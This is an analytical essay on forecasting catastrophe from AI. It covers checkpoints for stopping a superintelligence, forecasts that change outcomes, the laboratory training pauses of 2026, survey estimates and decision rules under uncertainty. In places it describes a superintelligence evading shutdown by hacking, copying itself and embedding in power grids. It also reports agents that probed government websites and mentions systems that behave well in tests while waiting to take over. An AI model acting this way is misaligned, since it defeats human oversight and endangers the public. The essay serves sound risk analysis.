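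(1) Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, its development would have to pass several checkpoints.

(2) These include whether people build it, give up control of the resources it needs, fully automate the economy, or let it use weapons of mass destruction, and whether they can shut it down.

(3) At any checkpoint they encounter, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the threat by making appropriate decisions. Supporters of the argument add that a superintelligence would at first need people to supply electricity and chips, so it would have a reason to keep them alive.

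Swoboda and colleagues see little promise in the later checkpoints, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks, and store copies of itself in many places before anybody tried to switch it off. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage.

Most of this depends on how capable the system is. AISI isolated its misbehaving agents' machines within an hour, so the last checkpoint still works for systems like those. But the point about power grids also applies to much weaker systems. An electricity company might hesitate to switch off software it had relied on for years, even if the software had no wish to survive.

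Swoboda and colleagues consider the decision whether to build a superintelligence the best place to intervene, but point out that this works only if people recognize that a system would be dangerous before they finish it, and then cooperate to stop everyone from building it. Models sometimes acquire abilities that their developers did not expect, and researchers understand little of what goes on inside them. Experts may therefore disagree about whether it is time to stop, and companies have a financial reason to play down the danger. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published a letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, but no leading laboratory joined. Swoboda and colleagues infer that there is no good reason to expect laboratories to act responsibly when much more is at stake.

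The argument also shows only that people *can* prevent a catastrophe, even if every checkpoint works, whereas a forecast depends on how likely they are to do so. Most smokers can quit, but many never do. If people have a 60% chance of recognizing the danger in time, and a 30% chance of agreeing to stop once they recognize it, the chance that they stop is 18%, even though only their own decisions keep it from being 100%. Listing checkpoints is still useful because forecasters can see which probabilities to look for, and governments can see where they might raise them.

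### Forecasts that change the outcome

The table of policies assumed that the government's decision doesn't depend on the forecast. But people often publish forecasts of catastrophe because they want a government to act. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, quotes the sociologist W. I. Thomas's remark that if people "define situations as real, they are real in their consequences". The usual illustration is the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and all withdraw their money. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

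He had already discussed the opposite case, a *self-defeating* forecast, in 1936. Marx predicted that workers would become steadily poorer as capitalism developed. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organized partly because of it, and their unions helped keep it from coming true.

In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy gives an example from finance. If investors believe a forecast that a bubble will burst next March, they sell immediately, which makes the bubble burst now. He concludes that any public prediction of the date invalidates itself.

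A public forecast of something people are able to prevent can still be accurate if the forecaster knows how they will respond. She can allow for their response and publish a number that will be right once they have responded. The economist Herbert Simon showed this in 1954 with the example of a pollster whose published prediction makes some voters switch sides, perhaps out of sympathy for the candidate who is behind. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made a similar argument about prices in the same year.

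Suppose a catastrophe has a 30% chance of happening if nobody expects one, and that people take precautions in proportion to the announced probability q, so that the true probability becomes

0.3 × (1 − q).

| Announced probability | True probability after the announcement |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 30% | 21% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 100% | 0% |

A forecaster who announces 30% has calculated the risk correctly for a world that doesn't hear her, but in the world that does, the risk is 21%. If she then corrects her announcement to 21%, people relax slightly and the risk rises to 23.7%. To find a stable forecast, she has to solve

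q = 0.3 × (1 − q), so 1.3q = 0.3 and q = 0.3 / 1.3 = 23.1%.

This is a *fixed point*, a value that the response leaves unchanged. At least one exists whenever a small change in the announcement makes only a small change in the true probability. If she announces 0%, the true probability can't be lower, and if she announces 100%, it can't be higher. The two must be equal at some announcement from 0% to 100%, because the true probability can't go from above the announcement to below it without matching it along the way. Simon used a more general result, L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

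The proof fails if the response to forecasts changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a government does nothing about forecasts below 25%, leaving the risk at 30%, but takes strict measures if the forecast is 25% or more, cutting the risk to 2%. Every forecast below 25% is then too low and every other forecast is too high, so even a forecaster who knows about the threshold can't publish an accurate one.

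In practice, she probably wouldn't know exactly where the threshold was. If she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 15% to 35%, each extra percentage point she announces within that range makes strict measures five percentage points more likely, and there is a fixed point again at 21.25%. The government would then have a 31.25% chance of acting, and

0.3125 × 2% + 0.6875 × 30% = 21.25%.

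She can't find this number by announcing a forecast and repeatedly correcting it. If she announced 22%, the risk would become 20.2%. Announcing 20.2% would then make it 22.7%, and announcing 22.7% would make it 19.2%, so the error would grow each time. She has to work out the response to her forecast before she announces it.

Knowing that a stable forecast exists is therefore much easier than finding it. Pollsters can study how voters responded to earlier polls, but nobody has measured how governments respond to different probabilities of extinction. An inaccurate forecast can also be more useful than an accurate one. In the first example, announcing 100% would prevent the catastrophe, as long as people went on believing announcements that always turned out to be false.

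A forecaster can avoid most of these difficulties by publishing conditional predictions. "The risk is 30% if nobody takes precautions" remains true when people hear it and take precautions, just as "this dam will probably fail if the reservoir is full" remains true when the operators lower the water. MIRI's warning has this form, so governments would not refute it by halting development in response.

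### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

The French philosopher Dupuy thinks that conditional warnings don't work. In his view, people usually fail to prevent a catastrophe because they don't believe what they know, rather than because they are uncertain. He cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, to whom the First World War had seemed both probable and impossible until the day Germany declared war on France. Dupuy argues that a catastrophe won't seem real enough to make people change how they live as long as they see it as one possibility among many.

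Dupuy therefore proposes an "enlightened" form of doomsaying, in which people treat the future as fixed and the catastrophe as part of it. They imagine looking back at the present from after the catastrophe and ask what they could have done to prevent it (Guggenberger 2017, *Enlightened Doomsaying*). Dupuy calls the ordinary picture of time, a tree whose branches are the possible futures, "occurring time". His alternative, "projected time", is a loop in which people's expectations of the future help to produce it, and the resulting future must match those expectations.

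Dupuy takes French economic planning after the Second World War as his model of a successful loop. The planners consulted widely and published a picture of the future economy that people wanted and found credible enough to act on, and their actions made it come true.

A catastrophe can't work in the same way. If people believe in it and prevent it, it was never part of the future they were supposed to be looking back from, so the more successful the warning is, the more clearly it is false. Dupuy compares the doomsayer to a fictional judge who kills people because they are destined to commit crimes, which ensures that the crimes never happen.

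Dupuy's solution is to add an exception. The picture of the future should be repulsive and credible enough that people will act to prevent it, "barring an accident". If the accident has a small probability ε, deterrence works with probability 1 − ε, and Dupuy argues that it works *because* ε is greater than zero. He compares this to a quantum system in a combination of two states, and insists that the accident is already part of the future rather than one of several possible futures.

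His observation about zero is right, but the ordinary picture of time can explain it. Suppose people are so alarmed by even small risks that an announced probability of 0.5% is enough to remove the danger completely, and that the true probability is

0.3 × (1 − 200q)

for announcements up to 0.5%. The fixed point is then 0.3/61, or about 0.49%. It is small because people respond strongly, but it can't be zero, because if everyone believed that the risk was zero, nobody would take precautions and it would return to 30%. A small remaining risk keeps people careful, and nothing in this requires the future to be fixed.

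Without the metaphysics, enlightened doomsaying is a technique for making a danger vivid, and may be a good one. Engineers sometimes do something similar when they imagine that a project has failed and ask why. But they can't use the technique to learn how likely the failure is. People can imagine looking back on any number of catastrophes, including ones that would never have happened, so they may spend money preventing the wrong ones. If they take the fixed future literally, they may also conclude that nothing can be done. Dupuy believes that free will and a fixed future are compatible, but people who hear only "the catastrophe will happen" won't know his argument for this.

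He is more persuasive when he argues that a catastrophe people prevent goes on seeming impossible, so their efforts look wasted. Programmers spent years repairing software that might have failed on 1 January 2000 because it stored only the last two digits of the year. Few serious failures occurred, and many people decided that the danger had been imaginary. The small number of failures could not show whether they were right, but programmers could check by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a program and seeing whether it failed. This tests the conditional prediction that the program would fail if left unrepaired, even if the repairs have made the forecast of failure false. Some claims about dangerous AI can be tested similarly, by removing a safeguard in a closed environment, but nobody could safely do this with a system capable of killing everyone.

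### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 offer a partial test of these ideas. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, after the break-in at Hugging Face, it suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training again because its agents had probed American government websites, and that it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

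The laboratories' response to the 2023 letter showed a trend but did not establish a law that they never pause. They later paused under different conditions, when they had breaches of their own to explain. Swoboda and colleagues were therefore too quick to infer from 2023 how laboratories would behave when more was at stake. But the pauses don't show that the checkpoints work, because the companies recognized the danger after their agents had acted, and each paused its own work without binding anyone else. If a system could cause an irreversible disaster on its first attempt, recognizing the danger afterwards would be too late.

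Cooperation is harder than a pause by one company. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of development, and for governments to cooperate internationally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company can coordinate the industry by itself. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay appeared.

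Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. In February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A forecaster therefore needs two probabilities that Anthropic will pause, a higher one if its rivals are far behind and a lower one if they are close.

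The pauses are weak evidence about how companies respond to forecasts, because they followed breaches. Researchers had been publishing high probabilities of extinction for years without causing any comparable pause. If companies respond strongly to incidents but hardly at all to announcements, a forecaster can publish her estimate without worrying much that publishing it will make it wrong, but she has to include the effect of future incidents. A minor breach may lower the risk by leading to better safeguards, or raise it if one company stops and a less careful rival overtakes it.

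## How precisely the probability of catastrophe can be known

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of the usual ways of estimating a probability works for extinction caused by AI. They accept that unique events can have probabilities and don't mind academics or companies estimating this one, but they object to governments restricting what people do because of a number that nobody can justify to those harmed by the restrictions.

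### Past cases, models and judgment

Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer looks at earlier accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might change by 20% if it used different records. Political events are harder to classify. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is much harder still to classify. People have compared it to the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but they think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

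Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that the parts of an AI catastrophe have precedents even if the whole does not. Machines already outperform people at many narrow tasks, AI systems and companies often fail to do what their owners want, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate. Tokson thinks a forecaster can use such cases to estimate the probability of each part, then multiply the probabilities.

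This is a good answer to the claim that history is no guide, but it doesn't yet give a probability. A list of misaligned systems gives no rate unless somebody also counts the systems that worked. An extinction rate 1,000 times higher than a very low one may still be low, and most species that live alongside people have survived so far. As with Carlsmith's product, each estimate must also assume that the earlier steps have happened.

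Another way to get a probability is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, from which they can extrapolate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs as much computation as a brain, but even if they are right, the arrival date is not evidence about whether people will keep control. A weaker model can still help identify which inputs matter, as Righetti's did for biological attacks.

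Without enough cases or a good theory, forecasters rely on judgment. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions) spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the middle half of the superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI system might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

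Such disagreement shows that many of the forecasters are badly wrong, but it doesn't show which ones. It also doesn't justify treating the probability as zero, as a government would in effect do if it ignored the danger until somebody could measure it.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record gives governments little reason to trust their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe without understanding the reasoning behind it. They point out that someone who predicts elections well may know nothing about AI, and that the usual scoring methods hardly penalize people who overestimate rare events.

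They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event. G does too, but never answers below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

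Those figures are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so one may get an easier set. If both answer the same questions, roughly 100,000 are enough under either method, or roughly 1,000 if every question concerns an event with a probability below 1%. A simpler check uses 300 independent events. Someone who gives each a 1% probability should expect about three to happen. If she is right, the probability that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so if none did, that would suggest she exaggerates small risks. The harder problem is finding 300 events that call for the same kind of judgment as AI extinction.

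Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring method imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to aim high. They acknowledge that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but decline to discuss them because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but it can't establish whether the estimates are too high.

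### Two accounts of the same present

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) makes a more technical argument. It calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific accounts arrive at about the same value given the available evidence. The probability that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, even if astronomers have never seen a similar one hit. They agree about gravity, and each new observation narrows down the asteroid's path, so they reach nearly the same answer whatever their initial estimates.

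People who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. Suppose one account gives catastrophe a probability of 80% and another gives it 2%. Someone who finds them equally plausible should say

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 2% = 41%.

If both accounts predict everything that has happened so far equally well, the evidence favours neither, and the estimated probability of catastrophe stays at 41% however much of that evidence accumulates. Someone who began with 90% confidence in the first account would keep an estimate of 72%, and someone who began with 10% confidence in it would keep an estimate of 10%.

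Now suppose researchers observe something that is four times as likely on the first account as on the second. Even odds become four to one, so the first account's share rises to 80%, and the probability of catastrophe becomes

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 2% = 64%.

A second, independent observation of the same strength would raise it to 75%, and a third to 79%. Three such observations would bring people with quite different starting points close together. The argument therefore depends on whether the rival accounts predict the same things.

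The two accounts differ on several things that people can observe. Someone who expects catastrophe should expect fixes that work on today's models to fail more often on more capable ones, abilities to arrive in jumps that surprise developers, and laboratories to carry on after serious incidents. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should expect roughly the opposite. Suppose the first account gives a 60% probability that a certain safety method stops working on the next generation of models, and the second gives 15%. The probability of catastrophe then rises from 41% to 64% if the method fails and falls to 27% if it still works.

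Tests may not settle the most important question, whether a system is safe or is waiting for a chance to take over, because both kinds of system would behave well in them. Researchers might tell the two apart by reading a system's goals from its internal workings, if they learn to do this reliably.

People may also interpret the same event in opposite ways. The post's example is a new model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. One person raises her probability of catastrophe because she sees evidence that AI is outrunning human control, while another lowers his because he thinks the model will frighten governments into regulating. Part of their disagreement can be tested by checking a year later whether governments did regulate. The post recommends that people with rival views choose such signs in advance, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing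 power, and agree on what each would mean.

The post appeals to simplicity to explain why people start from such different positions. An ideal reasoner might give more weight to theories that take fewer words to state, but the number of words depends on the language. A story about hidden goals is short in a language that has words for hidden goals, and long in one built around institutions and markets. Translating one language into the other always takes a limited number of words, so there is a limit to how much ideal reasoners who use different languages can disagree.

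A long record of safe AI would change the starting positions, contrary to the post's claim that even a thousand years of it would not. If the 80% is for a catastrophe by 2100, the probability of reaching 2100 safely is 20% on the first account and 98% on the second. Reaching 2100 safely would then lower the first account's share from 50% to 17%, but too late for the forecast to be useful.

A separate problem is how to define the event. Some writers define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but the post points out that nobody could confirm such a loss, because a recovery might come later. Defining it as a loss of expected value requires choosing which probabilities to use, a question Greaves discusses in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Forecasters can avoid both problems by asking whether more than 10% of humanity will die within five years, but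 that question leaves out a permanent loss of power in which nobody dies.

### A range instead of a number

A probability of 41% looks equally well supported whether it comes from thousands of cases or from weighing two untested theories against each other. *Imprecise probability* shows this difference by using a range or set of probabilities when the evidence does not single out one number. Someone who gives the first theory a weight of anywhere from 25% to 75% would put the probability of catastrophe between 21.5% and 60.5%.

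Giving a range is more honest than giving 41%, but the ends of the range need support too, and 25% is no easier to justify than 50%. Evidence also narrows a wide range slowly. If the first account's share could be anywhere from 1% to 99%, the probability of catastrophe is between 2.8% and 79.2%. After an observation that favours the first account four to one, it is between 5.0% and 79.8%, which is hardly any narrower. If the share could be anything from 0 to 100%, the range stays at 2% to 80% whatever anyone observes.

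A range may also fail to settle what to do. Suppose a woman thinks the probability of an international treaty on AI by 2035 is between 20% and 70%. A friend offers her two bets. The first wins her £15 if there is a treaty and loses her £10 if there isn't. The second wins her £15 if there is no treaty and loses her £10 if there is. The first is favourable only if a treaty is more than 40% likely, and the second only if it is less than 60% likely. If she refuses every bet that isn't favourable throughout her range, she refuses both, although taking both would earn her a certain £5. She can avoid this mistake by considering the bets together, but only if she knows that both will be offered.

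### Why averages can mislead

A forecaster can describe how likely each value in a range is, rather than reporting only the ends. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* does this for a version of Carlsmith's argument, using answers from 42 people interested in the subject, of whom 14 considered themselves experts. Their average probabilities for the argument's six steps were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%.

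The essay then treats the differences between people's answers as a measure of how uncertain each step is. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. A single low answer makes the product low, and high answers can't make up for it because even an answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% give 1.3%.

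The average of 18.7% therefore describes hardly any of the simulated worlds. The essay borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. If God tossed a coin to decide whether to create ten billion alien civilizations or none, the expected number would be five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. Similarly, someone who expects a risk of around 19% may be preparing for a world that is less likely than a much safer or much more dangerous one.

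The essay's headline figure is 1.6%, the *geometric mean* of the 5,000 products (the 5,000th root of all of them multiplied together). This figure is useful for describing a typical product, but it is a poor forecast. Suppose half of a thousand possible worlds have a 30% risk and the other half have a 0.1% risk. The geometric mean is

√(0.3 × 0.001) = 1.7%,

but about 150 of the 500 dangerous worlds and perhaps one of the others would suffer a catastrophe. That makes 15%, the ordinary average. Geometric means don't even behave like probabilities, since in this example the geometric mean for "no catastrophe" is 84%, and the two should add up to 100%. The essay reports that the ordinary average of its own products stays at around 15%, and admits that people might dispute whether 1.6% gives the fair betting odds.

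It also admits that its method fails if the steps are correlated. Suppose half of the respondents give 80% to each of two steps, and the other half give 20% to each. Mixing their answers at random gives an average product of 25%, but multiplying each person's own answers and then averaging gives 34%. Respondents' direct estimates of the overall probability of catastrophe averaged 23.2%, which is higher than 18.7%, as one would expect if people who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others.

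The survey doesn't show that 15% or 18.7% is reliable, because it measured how much 42 people disagree, and they could all be wrong in the same direction. But the essay makes a good case for finding out which kind of world we live in. It suggests studying whether people could contain a misbehaving system, since the experts and the other respondents disagreed most about that step.

### What forecasters say

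Published figures vary with who answers and what they are asked. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people estimated the probability of human extinction or severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, and some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with a median of about 50% among the audience at a Harvard University event. People choose whether to attend such events, and the Harvard question specified that AI development would be unimpeded, which made it closer to a conditional prediction.

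Tokson writes that a majority of AI experts put the probability of such an outcome at 10% or more. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers in the 2023 survey did so, which is a majority only at the top of the range.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2024 on a project in which 22 people with opposing views discussed AI risk at length. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the worried experts put it at 20%.

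Experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe depend on how fast AI progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a panel in May and June about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, so that AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert gives this a 2% probability by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the median expert gives it 10%.

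| Who answered | Event | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Harvard audience | The same, with AI development unimpeded | about 50% |
| Worried experts, 2024 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
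| Sceptics, 2024 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% |

The last two rows don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. Progress might be slow because the science is hard or because governments hold it back, and the risk could differ between those cases. Panelists did argue that rapid progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt.

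Turning these conditional predictions into a forecast requires a probability of rapid progress. An earlier round of the panel, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, seemed to put this at 23%, but the institute later corrected its description of the number. It had asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually choose "rapid" as the best description of events. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate would still have answered 23% if she expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

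A median forecast also doesn't show how much experts disagree or how uncertain each of them is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### How their forecasts have turned out

Some forecasts about what AI can do can already be checked against results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament now have answers. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given the results that AI systems achieved a 9.7% probability, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard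 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability, and experts 8.6%.

Forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much in 2024 as they did. Over all the questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple rule of predicting no change or a continuation of current trends. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than most individuals' forecasts.

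Another test of forecasts about AI is due soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours.

The tournament's underestimates of AI are a reason to raise the probability of premise (2), that very capable systems will exist, but not necessarily that of premise (1), that they would cause a catastrophe. Suppose a superforecaster thought such systems 20% likely, and catastrophe 10% likely if they existed. If she raises the first figure to 60% because of the Olympiad result, but has learned nothing about what such systems would do, she can keep the second at 10%. Her forecast of a catastrophe by that route should then rise from 2% to 6%.

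Nobody has scored the forecasts of catastrophe, and they can't be ranked indirectly by how well the forecasters did in the tournament, because participants who did well on its 38 questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than those who did badly. Forecasts of smaller disasters might eventually help. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and an even chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Someone who predicted such events accurately would show some understanding of how AI causes harm, but not of whether people would recover from it.

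### How much precision a decision needs

A government can often manage with a very rough probability. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and halves the probability p of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units. It pays, on average, if

½ × p × 1,000 > 1,

which means if p is above 0.2%. Of all the figures in the table, only the sceptics' 0.12% is lower. The other groups disagree by a factor of more than a hundred and should still all favour the precaution, if they accept these costs and benefits. If it costs 30 units instead, p has to exceed 6%, and the groups no longer agree. More precise estimates are worth the trouble only if they could put p on the other side of the threshold.

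The calculation also assumes that the precaution halves the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Suppose a precaution is 60% likely to reduce the risk by half and 40% likely to increase it by half. On average it reduces the risk by only a tenth, and p has to exceed 1% before it is worth 1 unit. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the precaution isn't worth taking at any p. Someone who doubts a restriction for this reason needs evidence about its effects. Readers of the essay object that Narayanan and Kapoor can't both call the risk unknowable and know that restrictions would raise it.

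Governments also need to compare the risk of catastrophe with and without their efforts to prevent it. Another reader of the essay points out that for asteroids, "without" means that nobody tries to divert them. For AI, "without" is hard to define, because companies try to make their systems do what customers want whether or not they care about catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Better protection against hackers might be one example. This approach requires no estimate of the probability, but it rules out any precaution that makes sense only if the risk is substantial, including some that cost little. They also argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate many existing laws, and that governments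 have long acted on risks they could only estimate roughly, such as pandemics and climate change.

Their worry about very large losses is more serious. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 billion units because it prevents all future lives, the precaution is worth taking whenever p is above one in 500 billion, and nobody can tell such a probability from zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any finite loss. But an objection to relying on tiny probabilities doesn't apply to someone who has good reasons for an estimate of 5%, so the dispute is then about whether the reasons for that estimate are good.

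### Planning for the worst case

When nobody can estimate the probabilities well, Tokson recommends *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He thinks this justifies regulating a new technology if regulation reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, even when nobody can weigh the other advantages and disadvantages.

Strictly applied, maximin supports this conclusion only if regulation removes the risk completely. If a catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units of value, and a precaution that uses up 1 unit only halves its probability, the worst outcome is a loss of 1,001 units with the precaution, because the catastrophe might still happen, and 1,000 without it. Maximin would therefore reject the precaution, however likely the catastrophe was.

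A defender can avoid this result by comparing *expected* losses at the worst probability in the range. If p is between 2% and 80%, the expected loss could be as high as 800 units without the precaution, but only 401 with it. But this version relies on probabilities again, and the decision depends only on the top of the range. A government that followed it would pay up to 400 units for the precaution, which would be worth only 10 if the true probability were 2%. Anyone who wanted more spending could justify it by getting a single theory with a higher probability taken seriously.

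In the 1970s, the economist John Harsanyi objected that people who followed maximin could never cross a street, since they might be run over. Tokson can answer that he recommends maximin only for risks that are both catastrophic and non-trivial. But he needs at least a rough probability to tell which risks are non-trivial, so he can't entirely avoid the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

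Restrictions can have terrible worst cases too. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* mentions the possibility that governments slow AI research and a pandemic then wipes everyone out because no AI system can develop a cure. This may be much less likely than a catastrophe caused by AI, but strict maximin ignores how likely outcomes are. If extinction is possible with or without the restrictions, the worst outcomes of both courses are about equally bad, and a government has to choose based on which course makes extinction less probable.
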